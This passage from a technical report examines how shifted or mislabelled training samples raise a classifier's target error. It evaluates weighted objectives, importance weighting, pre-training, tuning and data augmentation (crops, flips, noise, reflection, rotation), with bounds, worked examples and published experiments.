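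Ben-David and colleagues had already published an equivalent formula and tried the idea on Amazon reviews. Their target task was to tell positive from negative reviews of clothing, and the additional data were reviews of other products, such as books and DVDs. For a linear classifier using 1,600 common words and word pairs, and a typical distance between products, they put the cut-off at about 3,130 target reviews. Intermediate values of $\alpha$ gave lower errors than using only the target reviews, only the others, or all reviews pooled. The $\alpha$ that minimised an approximate version of the bound also gave a low error in each comparison, so the formula can be a useful guide even though there were far too few data for the bound to give meaningful error rates.

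The bound has this cut-off, whereas the threshold example always gives shifted samples some weight, because the penalty for bias grows differently in the two. It grows in proportion to the weight on the shifted samples in the bound, but with the square of that weight in the threshold example, so there a small enough weight adds almost no penalty. A result of $\alpha^*=1$ therefore means that shifted samples cannot improve this particular worst-case guarantee, though they may still improve the classifier.

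### Why the bound misses the dip

The same difference explains why the bound cannot predict that the error in pooled training first falls and then rises. With $\alpha=n/(n+m)$ and $s=1/(n+m)$, the bound becomes

$$e_t^*+K\sqrt s+2D(1-ns)$$

This curve bends downwards everywhere as a function of $s$, so it can have a peak but not a valley. The excess error in the threshold example is roughly proportional to $s+\delta^2(1-ns)^2$, which bends upwards and can have a valley. Shrinking $K$ or $D$ would tighten the bound but would not give it a valley.

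De Silva and colleagues worked out a detailed version of the bound for the threshold example. For $n=100$, $\delta=0.16$ and a failure probability of 5%, it gives about 2.55 with no shifted samples, 2.6 with 24 and 1.6 as their number grows without limit. An error rate cannot exceed 1, so these values place no limit on the error, and they move in the opposite direction to the true error. Part of the problem is that $\lambda$ includes errors no classifier could avoid. In this example the classes overlap so much that $\lambda$ is about 0.62 even when the two distributions are identical, so the bound includes a penalty for shift even when there is none. The bound's shape agrees better with the true error when the shift and the target sample are both large.

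### Neural networks trained with known origins

De Silva and colleagues tested the weighted objective on photographs and sketches from PACS and on pairs of CIFAR-10 tasks. They compared pooled training, equal weights for the two groups, and a searched $\alpha$, at first without augmentation.

On PACS, equal weights were enough to make the target error trend downwards as the number of sketches grew, but not on the CIFAR-10 pairs, where the shifted images show entirely different classes. De Silva and colleagues suggest that photographs and sketches of the same animals are similar enough for a crude weight to work. This is consistent with the threshold arithmetic, which shows that equal weights work only when the shift is small. Searching for $\alpha$ lowered the error further in all the featured cases.

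On the CIFAR-10 pairs, the best $\alpha$ was very close to 1 but never exactly 1. De Silva and colleagues conclude that shifted samples always bring some benefit, even if it is marginal. That is plausible, but their search could not have selected 1, because it was not among the ten values they tried for each number of shifted samples. Each search also started from the best value for the previous, smaller number of shifted samples, so $\alpha$ could not fall as more were added. This matters because the best weight on the shifted group grows with its size in both the threshold example and the bound below its cut-off. The experiment is good evidence that a high $\alpha$ prevents the harm, but weaker evidence that keeping very different images is better than deleting them.

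The weighted objective also required a change in how training batches are drawn. With 20 shifted samples for every target sample, nearly half of all random batches of 16 would contain no target samples, so there would be nothing to apply the weight $\alpha$ to. De Silva and colleagues therefore fixed the share of target samples in every batch at 50% or 75%. They tested this on one pair, airplanes and automobiles mixed with ships and trucks. The share made little difference with equal weights, but 75% gave the lowest error with a searched $\alpha$.

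### Do weights still matter when a network fits all its data?

Weighting training samples matters when a model can't fit them all, because the weights influence which errors it makes. A large network may be able to label every training sample correctly, both target and shifted, which leaves no errors to trade off. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, tested this by training networks on 5,000 cats and 5,000 dogs from CIFAR-10, with errors on one class weighted up to 256 times as heavily as errors on the other. The weights strongly affected predictions early in training. After 1,000 passes through the data, the share of test images that the networks classified as dogs had no clear relation to the weights.

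Removing training images of one class did have a lasting effect, which supports deleting samples rather than weighting them for such networks. L2 regularisation, a penalty on large parameters, helped the sample weights keep some influence. Batch normalisation, which rescales the signals inside a network, also helped, but dropout, which switches off random units during training, did not.

The explanation is clearest for a linear classifier trained on data that a straight boundary can separate. With the usual cross-entropy loss, training moves the boundary towards the one farthest from the nearest points of either class. Giving a point a weight of three is like including it three times, and extra copies in the same place don't change which boundary that is. *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (Xu, Ye and Ruan, 2021) proves that training converges to the same boundary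 whatever the weights, but very slowly. Its upper bound on the remaining gap shrinks as $1/\log t$ after $t$ steps, so going from a thousand steps to a million only halves the bound.

De Silva and colleagues reply that $\alpha$ did change the target error in their networks, perhaps because the loss of a deep network approaches zero but never reaches it. Their observation is more convincing than their explanation, because Xu and colleagues' result already covers losses that never reach zero, and the weights still eventually lose their effect. More likely, $\alpha$ mattered because De Silva and colleagues stopped training long before that point. They also used a weak L2 penalty, and their small network contained batch normalisation.

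Later work mostly supports this reading. Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, trained a small network on four digits, two with 100 images each and two with 10. Without re-weighting, the network separated the common digits by step 40 but didn't begin to tell the rare ones apart until step 183. With re-weighting, it improved on all four together by step 70. In their simplified mathematical model, re-weighting changes the order of learning but not the end state.

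The choice of loss also matters. *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?* (Wang, Chatterji and colleagues, 2021) traces the problem to cross-entropy, which shrinks exponentially as a network grows more confident. With a loss that shrinks more slowly, the weights continue to affect the final boundary of a linear classifier. In the paper's network experiments, this change improved accuracy by up to 9% over weighted cross-entropy.

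All these experiments weight classes or subgroups, while the objective here weights samples by origin. Jain and colleagues provide more direct evidence. They trained neural networks to classify film reviews from IMDB, the target, with added reviews from Rotten Tomatoes. A well-chosen weight gave a lower error than training on either source alone or on the pooled data, and adding more Rotten Tomatoes reviews could make pooled training worse. Weighting by origin can therefore work in neural networks, but the best $\alpha$ depends on the loss, the regularisation and the length of training, so a team that changes any of these should search for it again.

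### The two things a team must have

De Silva and colleagues present the weighted objective only as a proof of concept, because using it requires knowing the origin of every training sample and having held-out target samples to choose $\alpha$.

Knowing each sample's origin matters more than having held-out data. A team that knows the origins but has no held-out data can still delete the shifted samples, which gives almost all of the benefit when the shift is large. A team with only held-out data can find out that its target error is too high, but it has no $\alpha$ to adjust.

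Choosing $\alpha$ can also require a lot of held-out target data. Measuring an error rate of about 31% with a standard error of one percentage point takes roughly 2,000 target samples. Comparing two values of $\alpha$ on the same samples may take fewer, because the resulting classifiers agree on most of them. But a team with 100 target samples for training is unlikely to have thousands more, and if it did, adding them to the training set might help more than finding the best weight.

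## Does augmentation stop the harm when the shifted samples are unknown?

Augmentation doesn't need the records that the weighted objective requires, which few teams have. De Silva and colleagues tested whether augmentation removes the harm when nobody knows which samples are shifted. It lowered the target error, but the error still rose as they added shifted samples.

### Lower error is not the same as less harm

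A classifier trained with augmentation can make fewer mistakes and still lose just as much from shifted samples. Let $e(m)$ be the target error without augmentation when the training set contains $m$ shifted samples, and let $e_A(m)$ be the target error with augmentation. The harm is the increase over the error with no shifted samples, so augmentation reduces the harm by

$$[e(m)-e(0)]-[e_A(m)-e_A(0)]=[e(m)-e_A(m)]-[e(0)-e_A(0)]$$

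The right-hand side is the benefit of augmentation on the mixed training set minus its benefit on the clean one. Augmentation therefore reduces the harm only if it helps more on the mixed set than on the clean one.

In an invented example, 2,000 shifted samples raise the error from 33% to 37% without augmentation and from 30% to 34% with it. Augmentation lowers the error by three points with or without the shifted samples, but those samples still add four points. A team that has a trusted test set but cannot clean its training data would see only the fall from 37% to 34%. It could easily conclude that augmentation had undone the harm, because it has no clean training set with which to measure the 30% error.

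### The test on birds and cats

De Silva and colleagues trained their wide residual network of depth 10 to tell birds from cats, using 100 target images and up to 2,000 shifted images of ships labelled "bird" and trucks labelled "cat". They kept the two labels equally common and averaged the results over ten runs. They augmented the images in a way that is common for small images, by adding a border, cropping a random window so that the picture moves slightly, and mirroring some of the pictures left to right.

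Augmentation reduced the error overall, but the error rose with or without it as ships and trucks made up more of the training set. The paper gives these results only as curves. Judging from the plot, the errors were roughly 25% to 40%, compared with 50% for guessing. The classifiers were weak, as expected with 100 target images.

The paper also gives no figure for how steeply each curve rises. Augmentation may have made the rise gentler, which would count as removing some of the harm under the formula above. The paper reports only that augmentation did not remove all the harm.

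### Pre-training and tuning

De Silva and colleagues tried two other remedies on the same images of birds, cats, ships and trucks. One was pre-training, in which a network learns from a separate dataset before it learns from the training set. They pre-trained the network for 100 passes through 14,000 ImageNet pictures of birds and cats. They then trained only its final layer for 50 passes through the mixed training set, and all its layers for another 50 passes at a tenth of the original learning rate.

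Pre-training also lowered the error overall, but the error still rose as the number of ships and trucks in the training mixture grew. This happened even though the pre-training data were very favourable. There were 140 pre-training images for every target image, they showed the same two classes (birds and cats), and in the CINIC-10 experiment ImageNet pictures had kept lowering the error on CIFAR-10 pictures.

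A team with 14,000 correctly labelled pictures of birds and cats would do better to train only on those pictures, or to use them as a trusted sample to look for images in the mixed set that resemble neither animal. The experiment therefore doesn't represent a team that knows nothing about its data, but it does show that a good starting point offers limited protection when later training gives shifted samples up to 95% of the weight.

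The experiment with 14,000 images is weaker evidence about the large pre-trained networks that many teams now start from, which learn from far more images and classes. Such a network might already represent ships and birds so differently that its final layer could fit both groups without moving the boundary between birds and cats. But it might also need so few target samples that shifted ones would have little variance left to remove, so even the initial benefit could disappear. The experiment can't show which effect would be larger.

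The other remedy was to tune the hyperparameters, which are settings chosen before training, such as the learning rate. For each run and each number of shifted samples, De Silva and colleagues used a separate automated search to find the settings that worked best on validation data containing only birds and cats. The error still rose with the number of shifted samples. The plot's error axis runs from about 33% to 37.5%, so the tuned error varied by only a few percentage points.

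The main experiments used the same learning rate and the same penalty on large parameters for every training set. Settings that suit 100 images might not suit 2,100, which alone could have raised the error. Because the search chose new settings for every number of shifted samples, its result makes it unlikely that such a mismatch explains the whole rise.

A real team could not run this search, because it would have no target-only validation data. De Silva and colleagues argue that if the rise persists even with such data, it is guaranteed to occur in practice. "Guaranteed" is too strong for a finite search on one pair of tasks, but the argument is reasonable for this pair, because validation data made up mostly of ships and trucks would favour settings that work well on those classes.

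A team would probably combine augmentation with pre-training and some tuning, but the paper reports each remedy separately and doesn't show whether the rise persists when they are used together.

### The same augmentation with known origins

In another experiment, De Silva and colleagues applied the same crops and flips but used their knowledge of which samples were shifted. They used the small convolutional network, and the target task was now to tell airplanes from automobiles, again with 100 images. The shifted samples were again ships and trucks.

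In a second test of augmentation alone, with a different network and target task, pooled training with augmentation still performed poorly when there were many shifted samples. Weighting the target and shifted groups equally was enough to make the error fall steadily. Searching for a value of $\alpha$, the weight on the target group, lowered the error further.

De Silva and colleagues had trained the same network on the same pair of tasks without augmentation, so the results can be set side by side:

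| Training objective | Without augmentation | With crops and flips |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled | Error rises when shifted samples are numerous | Error remains poor when shifted samples are numerous |
| Equal weights | No steady fall | Steady fall |
| Searched $\alpha$ | Lower error than with equal weights | Lower error than with equal weights |

Augmentation and equal weighting together were enough to stop the harm on this pair, but neither was enough alone. Augmentation also seems to have lowered error overall, since the plot's error axis runs from about 14% to 20% without it and from about 12% to 16% with it. These axis ranges indicate the range of the errors rather than the exact benefit.

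With 2,000 shifted samples, the target samples carry about 5% of the weight in pooled training and 50% with equal weights, so equal weighting makes each target sample count 20 times as much as a shifted one. With augmentation, the search chose an $\alpha$ of roughly 0.91 to 0.93, again estimated from the plot. At 0.92 and the same number of shifted samples, each target sample counts about 230 times as much as a shifted one.

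One plausible reason augmentation and weighting work better together is that augmentation varies the target images that weighting repeats. When target images fill half of every batch, as in some of the weighted runs, each one appears 20 times for every pass through 2,000 shifted images. A network can easily memorise 20 identical copies, but augmentation makes most of them slightly different. The paper doesn't test this explanation.

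Weighted training also fixed the share of target images in each batch, while pooled training drew its batches at random, so the improvement could in principle come from the batches instead of the weights. The weights are the more likely cause, because changing that share made little difference with equal weights on the same pair of tasks.

The choice of tasks probably made equal weighting look better than it would in general. Ships here share a label with airplanes and trucks share one with automobiles, under the same labelling rule that made ships "birds" and trucks "cats". A truck looks much more like a car than like a cat, and ships and airplanes often both appear against a plain blue background. The network may therefore learn much from the shifted samples that is useful for the target task. The steady fall in error as ships and trucks are added at equal weight supports this, because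 it means that keeping them gives a lower error than deleting them all. A team whose shifted samples conflict more with its target task can't assume that equal weights will work as well.

### What "does not help" means

De Silva and colleagues make two claims about augmentation that seem to conflict. They write that it "does not help" when the shifted samples are unknown, but also that it "may mitigate" some of the problems that such samples cause.

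The first phrase concerns pooled training and refers to the rise in error as shifted samples accumulate. It cannot refer to the error itself, because augmentation lowered the error overall in the same paper. The second phrase concerns the airplane and automobile experiment when the samples' origins are known and the training objective weights the two groups separately. Read this way, the statements are compatible.

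The claims need different amounts of evidence, however. In the abstract published with the conference paper, De Silva and colleagues make the most careful one, that augmentation, tuning and pre-training are not enough to ensure that the error doesn't increase with the number of shifted samples. One clear counterexample is enough to support that claim, and the experiment on birds and cats provides it. "Does not help" is a broader claim about augmentation, and two pairs of tasks with one recipe cannot establish it. They also cannot establish the claim that augmentation mitigates the rise in error only with a weighted objective.

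The augmentation recipe is mild. Padding, cropping and mirroring change where objects appear and which way they face, but leave colours, textures, outlines and labels almost untouched. De Silva and colleagues don't report results for mixup, strong colour changes, or methods that apply several random distortions to each image. These would alter the training images much more, but they still wouldn't turn a picture of a ship into a picture of a bird.

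Ships and trucks are also a hard case for any augmentation that keeps labels fixed, because they differ from the target in content. They are a good choice for finding one case in which augmentation fails, but a poor basis for estimating how often it fails, because many real shifts involve style, lighting or camera angle, which augmentation can imitate.

De Silva and colleagues could have run a more informative test on their rotated birds and cats and their blurred frogs and horses. The natural augmentations to try were random rotation and random blur, but the paper reports neither. Crops and flips would not be a substitute. For example, mirroring a picture that leans 60 degrees to the left makes it lean 60 degrees to the right instead of making it upright.

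Both augmentation experiments also used small networks and 100 target images of 32 by 32 pixels. A small target sample should help augmentation lower the error, but it is less clear whether it also helps augmentation reduce the harm. By the formula above, augmentation reduces the harm only if it lowers the error more for the mixed training set than for the 100 target images alone, and the mixed set has up to 21 times as many images.

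### Results for unseen test distributions

A later study, *Mixture Data for Training Cannot Ensure Out-of-distribution Generalization*, reports results that at first seem more favourable. The researchers tried the same three remedies with the same type of residual network. They trained it on their mixture of upright pictures and pictures rotated by 60 degrees, here of birds and cats, and tested it on unseen rotations of 30 and 135 degrees. They varied the total number of training images and averaged the results over ten runs.

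Crops and flips raised the error on the unseen rotations when there were few training images but reduced it when there were more, especially at 135 degrees. Pre-training on ImageNet sharply lowered the error at first. The pre-trained network remained better than one without pre-training, but its advantage shrank as the training set grew, and its error at 135 degrees still rose. Tuning the hyperparameters did not change the trend. It is unclear what this tuning involved, because its description covers how to fine-tune a pre-trained network instead of which settings the researchers searched.

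The results appear as curves and in words, without error figures in the text. Each run used 400 test images. At an error rate of 30%, the standard error would be about 2.3 percentage points for a single run and about 0.7 for the average of ten runs with separate test images, so small differences between the curves may be due to chance.

The researchers explain the benefit of augmentation by coverage. They consider all mixtures of the training distributions and let $\varepsilon$ be the largest distance between any two mixtures. An unseen distribution is covered if it lies within $\varepsilon$ of at least one mixture. Their upper bound on the test error contains the term $2\varepsilon$ for a covered distribution and the larger term $\varepsilon+\delta$ for an uncovered one, where $\delta > \varepsilon$ is the distance to the nearest mixture. On this account, augmentation helps by making the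 training data more varied, so that it covers more unseen distributions.

That explanation fits random rotation better than the recipe they used. Crops and flips of pictures at 0 and 60 degrees never produce a picture at 135 degrees. The improvement at 135 degrees may come from the classifier learning features that work somewhat better at every angle.

Shifted samples can raise the target error even though the training set already covers the target distribution, which is by definition one of the training distributions. More variety can help a model that must handle unfamiliar rotations, but a model that will only be used on upright photographs gains nothing from learning about rotated ones unless this also improves its handling of upright ones. The researchers distinguish their question from that of De Silva and colleagues on these grounds.

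The difference matters for a method they propose, which selects training samples without domain labels and so can be used on data of unknown origin. For each batch, a program learns to choose the images whose internal representations are farthest apart. Both this method and random selection lowered the error on unseen rotations and on paintings when the training set was large, but raised it when the training set was small. In a collection of photographs with a few sketches, however, the sketches would probably be among the images farthest from the rest, so the method would tend to keep the samples that a team might want to remove.

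More recent work on augmentation also mostly concerns unfamiliar test data. *D-GAP* (2025), which proposes blending images according to what the classifier is sensitive to, cites earlier findings that generic augmentation often disappoints because it doesn't match the particular shift. This agrees with what happened to the birds and cats, but those findings concern test data from another distribution, not unidentified samples in the training set.

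A brief search found no study from 2025 or 2026 that repeats De Silva and colleagues' test with strong augmentation or a large pre-trained network, though one may exist. Without such a study, the direct evidence on augmentation for unidentified shifted samples covers one mild recipe, two pairs of tasks and two small networks.

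## Why does augmentation lower the error yet leave the harm in place?

Call the target distribution $P$, the shifted distribution $Q$ and the contamination fraction $\varepsilon$. A mixed training set is then a sample from $(1-\varepsilon)P+\varepsilon Q$. Now apply a random transformation $T$ to every sample, such as a mirror flip half of the time, and write $TP$ and $TQ$ for the distributions of the transformed target and shifted samples. The training distribution becomes

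$$(1-\varepsilon)\,TP+\varepsilon\,TQ$$

Augmentation doesn't change the contamination fraction. Flipping a shifted image of a ship produces another shifted sample. Making more copies doesn't help, because it multiplies the shifted and target samples at the same rate.

But a transformation can change how much the two groups differ. For any model $h$, let $L_{TP}(h)$ and $L_{TQ}(h)$ be its expected losses on the transformed target and shifted samples. Apart from sampling error, pooled training on the augmented data minimises

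$$L_{TP}(h)+\varepsilon\,\big[L_{TQ}(h)-L_{TP}(h)\big]$$

If the bracket has the same value for every model the learner could choose, the shifted samples cannot affect the choice. For this, the two groups need to be alike only in whatever the learner uses. Shifted samples also do no harm if one model is best for both groups, which a large network may come close to achieving. If neither condition holds, some of the pull towards $Q$ remains.

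Success also depends on $P$, not $TP$, so a useful transformation must bring the shifted samples closer to the target without making the target samples misleading.

Mixup blends two samples. If the program picks both at random from data in which a fraction $\varepsilon$ is shifted, a blend contains at least one shifted sample with probability $1-(1-\varepsilon)^2$, which is 9.75% at 5% contamination. Mixup therefore spreads the shifted samples over nearly twice as many training images, but on average they still supply 5% of the content.

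### Averaging over transformed copies

Chen and colleagues' theory explains why augmentation can lower the error anyway. Chen and colleagues consider transformations that form a group, which means that combining any two gives another one in the set and that each can be undone. Rotations are an example. The orbit of an input $x$ is the set of all its transformed copies, such as one photograph at every angle. If $f$ is any quantity computed from the data, such as a loss or an estimate, its orbit average is

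$$\bar f(x)=\mathbb{E}_g\big[f(gx)\big]$$

Suppose that the transformations leave the data distribution exactly unchanged, so that $gX$ has the same distribution as $X$ for every $g$. Their lemma then gives, for a single number $f$,

$$\mathbb{E}\,\bar f(X)=\mathbb{E}\,f(X),\qquad \mathrm{Var}\,\bar f(X)=\mathrm{Var}\,f(X)-\mathbb{E}_X\big[\mathrm{Var}_g\,f(gX)\big]$$

Averaging over augmented copies of a sample keeps the mean and removes the variance that comes from differences between the copies. For example, a network's loss on a photograph of a cat may depend on which way the cat faces. In a small training set, the average loss then depends partly on how many cats happen to face left. Averaging each photograph's loss over both directions removes this dependence.

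Averaging an estimator over the transformations lowers its variance without changing its bias. With clean data, this is a clear improvement. With a mixed training set, part of that bias comes from the shifted samples, so the harm they cause remains.

*On the Benefits of Invariance in Neural Networks* (Lyle, van der Wilk and colleagues, 2020) restates the result for the training loss. For any fixed model, augmentation leaves the expected loss unchanged and lowers its variance. Mirrored birds and cats look like ordinary ones, and so do mirrored ships and trucks, so flips roughly satisfy the condition for both groups. Flips therefore leave every classifier's expected pooled loss about the same, including the part from ships and trucks. Augmentation can help training find the best classifier for the mixture more reliably, but it doesn't make that classifier any better at telling birds from cats.

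Lower variance can make the harm slightly larger. Suppose an augmentation halves the variance of the threshold in the two-class example and leaves its bias unchanged. By the earlier approximation, this lowers the target error by about 0.044 percentage points with 100 target samples and no shifted ones, but by only 0.022 points when 100 shifted samples are added. The error falls in both cases, but the increase caused by the shifted samples grows by 0.022 points, because those samples had already removed some of the variance, leaving less for augmentation to remove. Halving the variance also halves the share of shifted samples that the training set can contain before they do net harm.

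Real transformations usually change the data distribution a little. Chen and colleagues measure this change with the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance that probability has to move to turn one distribution into another. Let $W$ be the average distance between the distribution of an estimate $\hat\theta$ and its distribution after a transformation of the data. Averaging can then move the mean of the estimate by at most $W$. The mean squared error falls by the variance removed, give or take at most

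$$W\big(W+2\,|\mathrm{bias}|+4\,\|\hat\theta\|_\infty\big)$$

where the bias is that of the original estimate and $\|\hat\theta\|_\infty$ is the largest size the estimate can have. Augmentation is certain to help only if it removes more variance than this.

Chen and colleagues describe the requirement that the original estimator have little bias as minor, because there would be no point in using a badly biased one. But a team with unidentified shifted samples may be using one without knowing it, in which case the guarantee is weaker. A change in the mean can add bias, but it can also cancel bias that the shifted samples caused. To remove the harm, an augmentation has to change the mixture's distribution while leaving the target's about the same.

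Even the reduction in variance depends on how the learner uses the transformed data. *Data Augmentation in the Underparameterized and Overparameterized Regimes* (Huang, Orbanz and Austern, 2022) proves that for simple averages, augmentation reduces variance only if the transformations don't increase the variance of the data. For nonlinear estimators, augmentation can increase variance even when the transformations leave the data distribution unchanged. In one of the paper's simulations, augmentation made the estimates of ridge regression, a linear model with an L2 penalty, more variable. Lower variance is therefore a plausible explanation for the improvement in image classifiers, but the theory doesn't guarantee that augmentation lowers variance for every network and training procedure.

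### Noise and reflection in the threshold example

Adding random noise to the inputs is a common augmentation that requires no knowledge of the shift. In the threshold example, replace each input with $k$ copies and add independent noise with mean zero and variance $\tau^2$ to each copy. The noise doesn't change the expected class means, so the threshold still has

$$\mathbb{E}[\hat c]=\frac{m\Delta}{n+m},\qquad \mathrm{Var}[\hat c]=\frac{\sigma^2+\tau^2/k}{n+m}$$

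Adding noise does not change the bias from the shifted samples. It raises the variance, which approaches its original value as the number of copies grows. This agrees with Huang and colleagues' condition, since noise increases the variance of the data.

Noise can still help a model with many parameters. Lin, Kaushik and colleagues (2022), in *The good, the bad and the ugly sides of data augmentation*, show how for linear regression. Let $X$ contain the inputs, $y$ the labels, $\theta$ the model's coefficients and $N$ the total number of samples. If the transformed copies of each input average out to the original, the expected squared loss on the augmented data is

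$$\|X\theta-y\|^2+N\,\theta^\top C\,\theta$$

where $C$ is the average covariance of the copies around their originals. For independent noise of variance $\tau^2$ on every feature, the second term is $N\tau^2\|\theta\|^2$, which is an ordinary L2 penalty. This penalty can prevent the model from fitting accidents in a small sample. The first term, however, is the pooled loss on the original data, in which every shifted sample has the same weight as before.

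Reflection gives a very different result. For every pair $(x,y)$, add the copy $(-x,1-y)$, which reverses the sign of the input and swaps its class. If the original class means are $\hat\mu_0$ and $\hat\mu_1$ and the classes are equally common, the new means are

$$\hat\mu_1'=\frac{\hat\mu_1-\hat\mu_0}{2},\qquad \hat\mu_0'=\frac{\hat\mu_0-\hat\mu_1}{2}$$

These are exact opposites, so the threshold halfway between them is 0 in every training set, whatever $m$ and $\Delta$ are. Because 0 is also the best threshold for the target distribution, reflection removes both the bias and the variance without anyone identifying the shifted samples.

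A balance scale shows when such a copy is legitimate. Let $x$ be the measured weight in the right pan minus that in the left, and let $y$ record which pan actually holds the heavier object. Swapping the objects should reverse both $x$ and $y$. Suppose some readings come from a faulty scale that adds $\Delta$ to $x$. The reflected copy of a faulty reading has an error of $-\Delta$, so the two errors cancel. The team can do this without knowing which readings are faulty, as long as it knows that a correct scale treats both pans alike.

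The team has replaced knowledge about individual samples with knowledge about the transformation. In the general example, this knowledge is that the target distribution is symmetric about 0. Chen and colleagues give a starker example, in which someone wants to estimate the mean of a normal distribution from one observation. If the distribution is known to be symmetric about 0, its mean must be 0 and the observation adds nothing. Likewise, anyone who knows the centre of symmetry here could set the threshold without collecting data.

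The symmetry has to come from outside the mixed data. If a team instead estimates the midpoint of its own training set and reflects everything about that point, the new threshold is exactly that midpoint, so any bias remains. A wrong belief about the centre also increases the error. The table gives the target error for $n=100$, $\mu=0.5\sigma$ and $\Delta=\sigma$, using the exact error formula.

| Augmentation | No shifted samples | 100 shifted samples | 1,000 shifted samples |
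|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.94% | 32.96% | 36.91% |
| One noisy copy in place of each sample, $\tau=\sigma$ | 31.03% | 32.99% | 36.91% |
| Reflection about 0 | 30.85% | 30.85% | 30.85% |
| Reflection about $0.5\sigma$, the wrong centre | 32.93% | 32.93% | 32.93% |
| Reflection about the training set's midpoint | 30.94% | 32.96% | 36.91% |

Reflecting about a point half a standard deviation too high does about as much harm as 100 shifted samples. More target samples would dilute the shifted ones but would not correct the point of reflection. But with 1,000 shifted samples, even this reflection is better than none.

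Shifted samples still differ from target samples after reflection. In the target distribution, class 1 is centred on $\mu$, while the reflected shifted samples of class 1 form two groups, centred on $\mu-\Delta$ and $\mu+\Delta$. Their average is still $\mu$, and this classifier uses only the class averages. A model that also estimates how certain each prediction is would use the spread within each class too. With 50% contamination and $\Delta=\sigma$, that spread has a variance of $1.5\sigma^2$ instead of $\sigma^2$. Fisher's method would then place the threshold correctly but give log-odds of only about two thirds of their proper size, so some of the harm would remain in its confidence estimates.

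### When image transformations merge the two groups

Random rotation can help with rotated photographs in the same way that reflection helps with the threshold. Suppose the target photographs are upright and the shifted ones show the same kinds of objects turned by 60 degrees. If the program rotates every photograph by an angle drawn uniformly from the full circle, both groups are spread evenly over all angles. Then $TP=TQ$, and the contamination fraction no longer matters. Every shifted sample becomes an extra sample of a randomly rotated object, so the team keeps the reduction in variance without the bias towards 60 degrees.

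This works perfectly only if rotation changes nothing but the angle. Rotating a square image also leaves empty corners and blurs it slightly. Turning an image twice may leave stronger traces than turning it once, and a network could use them to tell the groups apart. Rotation also has a drawback on the target, because the network has to learn to recognise objects at every angle when the test photographs are all upright.

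A narrower range of angles avoids some of that drawback, but the groups may then have few or no final angles in common. If the program draws angles evenly between $-a$ and $a$ degrees, upright photographs and photographs turned by 60 degrees share none of their final angles when $a=30$, half when $a=60$ and two thirds when $a=90$. If the photographs are turned by 135 degrees instead, they share only a quarter even when $a=90$.

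Where the groups overlap only partly, the rest of the benefit depends on the network learning to ignore rotation in general, which augmentation doesn't ensure. Lyle and colleagues point out that training minimises a loss averaged over the transformations and doesn't require the same prediction for every copy. In their experiments, the invariance a network learned could fail on inputs outside the training distribution.

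A transformation can merge too much, as with rotated digits. Full rotation would merge upright digits with digits turned by 30 degrees, but it would also turn some 6s into 9s. If the two shapes matched perfectly, the network would train on the same images with both labels and could only guess between them. With ten equally common digits, that would add about 10 percentage points to the target error, because 6s and 9s make up a fifth of the test images and the network would mislabel half of them. Rotating by at most 60 degrees either way should keep 6s distinct from 9s, and the range of angles for digits turned by 30 degrees would still overlap by 75% with the range for upright ones.

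To remove the harm in the experiment on birds and cats, a transformation would have to erase the differences between ships and birds and between trucks and cats, while keeping the difference between birds and cats. Blanking out the whole picture would erase the difference between birds and cats too. Crops and flips preserve all three differences, so it is unsurprising that the harm persisted when De Silva and colleagues used them.

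### The shift that augmentation adds

A transformation can also move the training data away from the target when the original data are clean. Lin and colleagues analyse this case for linear models. They call an augmentation biased on average if the mean of an input's transformed copies differs from the input itself. Let $M_0$ be their error bound without this effect. With a biased augmentation, the mean squared error in regression is at most a constant times

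$$R_1^2\big(\sqrt{M_0}+R_2\big)^2$$

The factor $R_1$ comes from covariate shift, because the training inputs vary differently from the test inputs. The term $R_2$ comes from a mismatch between labels and inputs, because each label belongs to the original input while the model trains on altered copies. When the copies average to the original, $R_1=1$ and $R_2=0$.

Lin and colleagues leave open whether this bound is tight, so a high value doesn't prove that an augmentation does harm. Their definition is also so strict that even a mirror flip is biased on average, because the average of a photograph and its mirror image matches neither of them. Yet flipping may barely change the overall distribution of photographs.

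The effect is often milder in classification. For example, if an augmentation doubles every input, linear regression halves its coefficients, so its predictions on ordinary inputs are half as large as they should be. This is a serious error when the task is to predict a quantity, but it doesn't change the predicted class when only the sign of the prediction decides it. Lin and colleagues prove a more general version of this result, but they assume that a single feature determines the class and is independent of all the others. Deep networks that classify photographs are far from meeting these assumptions.

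Experiments on deep networks show that the damage can be concentrated in a few classes. In *Understanding the Detrimental Class-level Effects of Data Augmentation*, Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2024) trained a 50-layer residual network on ImageNet with random resized crops. Each crop is a random part of a picture, enlarged. By default, it can be as small as 8% of the picture's area. Such crops raise average accuracy, but earlier studies had found that they lower accuracy on some classes by as much as 20%.

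Kirichenko and colleagues attribute the losses to overlap between classes. A small crop of a car may show only a wheel but keeps the label "car". ImageNet also has a class for wheels, and the network learns to label some wheel pictures as cars. In this report's terms, the augmentation has turned correctly labelled photographs into samples with concept shift.

Part of the apparent damage comes from how ImageNet scores answers. Each test image has one official label, even if it shows several objects or fits several classes. Kirichenko and colleagues also used corrected labels that accept every plausible answer. For the 50 classes that strong cropping hurt most, the average drop in accuracy was 5% with the official labels but only 1% with the corrected ones. For "barn spider", accuracy fell from 63% to 47% with the official labels, but the strongest cropping gave the highest accuracy with the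 corrected ones.

Even with the corrected labels, however, accuracy fell by more than 4% in 37 classes, compared with 83 under the official labels, so some of the damage is real. The researchers found similar effects with other network designs, with mixup and colour changes, and on two smaller datasets. They also cite earlier evidence that standard augmentation can make networks rely more on misleading features. This matters for mixed data because such a feature may be what separates the sources.

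One remedy in that literature is to finish training on unaugmented images, which improved results on CIFAR. This should reduce the gap between $TP$ and $P$. With a mixed training set, though, the last stage would use the original mixture again, so any harm the augmentation removed could return.

Another remedy is to change the augmentation for particular classes. An earlier attempt applied strong augmentation only to the classes that benefited from it, but accuracy on the other classes still fell. This happened because the classes overlap, and a crop of a car can look like a wheel even if the pictures of wheels are not strongly augmented. Kirichenko and colleagues instead adjusted the augmentation of the classes that the network was predicting too often, such as "car", and raised accuracy on the affected group by 2.5%. Their method relies on class labels, so a team with birds and ships mislabelled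 as birds cannot use it to adjust the ships separately.

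## Which augmentations work from knowledge of the shift instead of the samples?

A team that cannot identify which images are shifted may still know how they differ from the rest. A pathologist, for example, can describe how stain colours vary between laboratories without knowing which laboratory prepared a given slide. Randomising stain colour uses this knowledge to make the two groups more alike, which crops and flips do only by chance.

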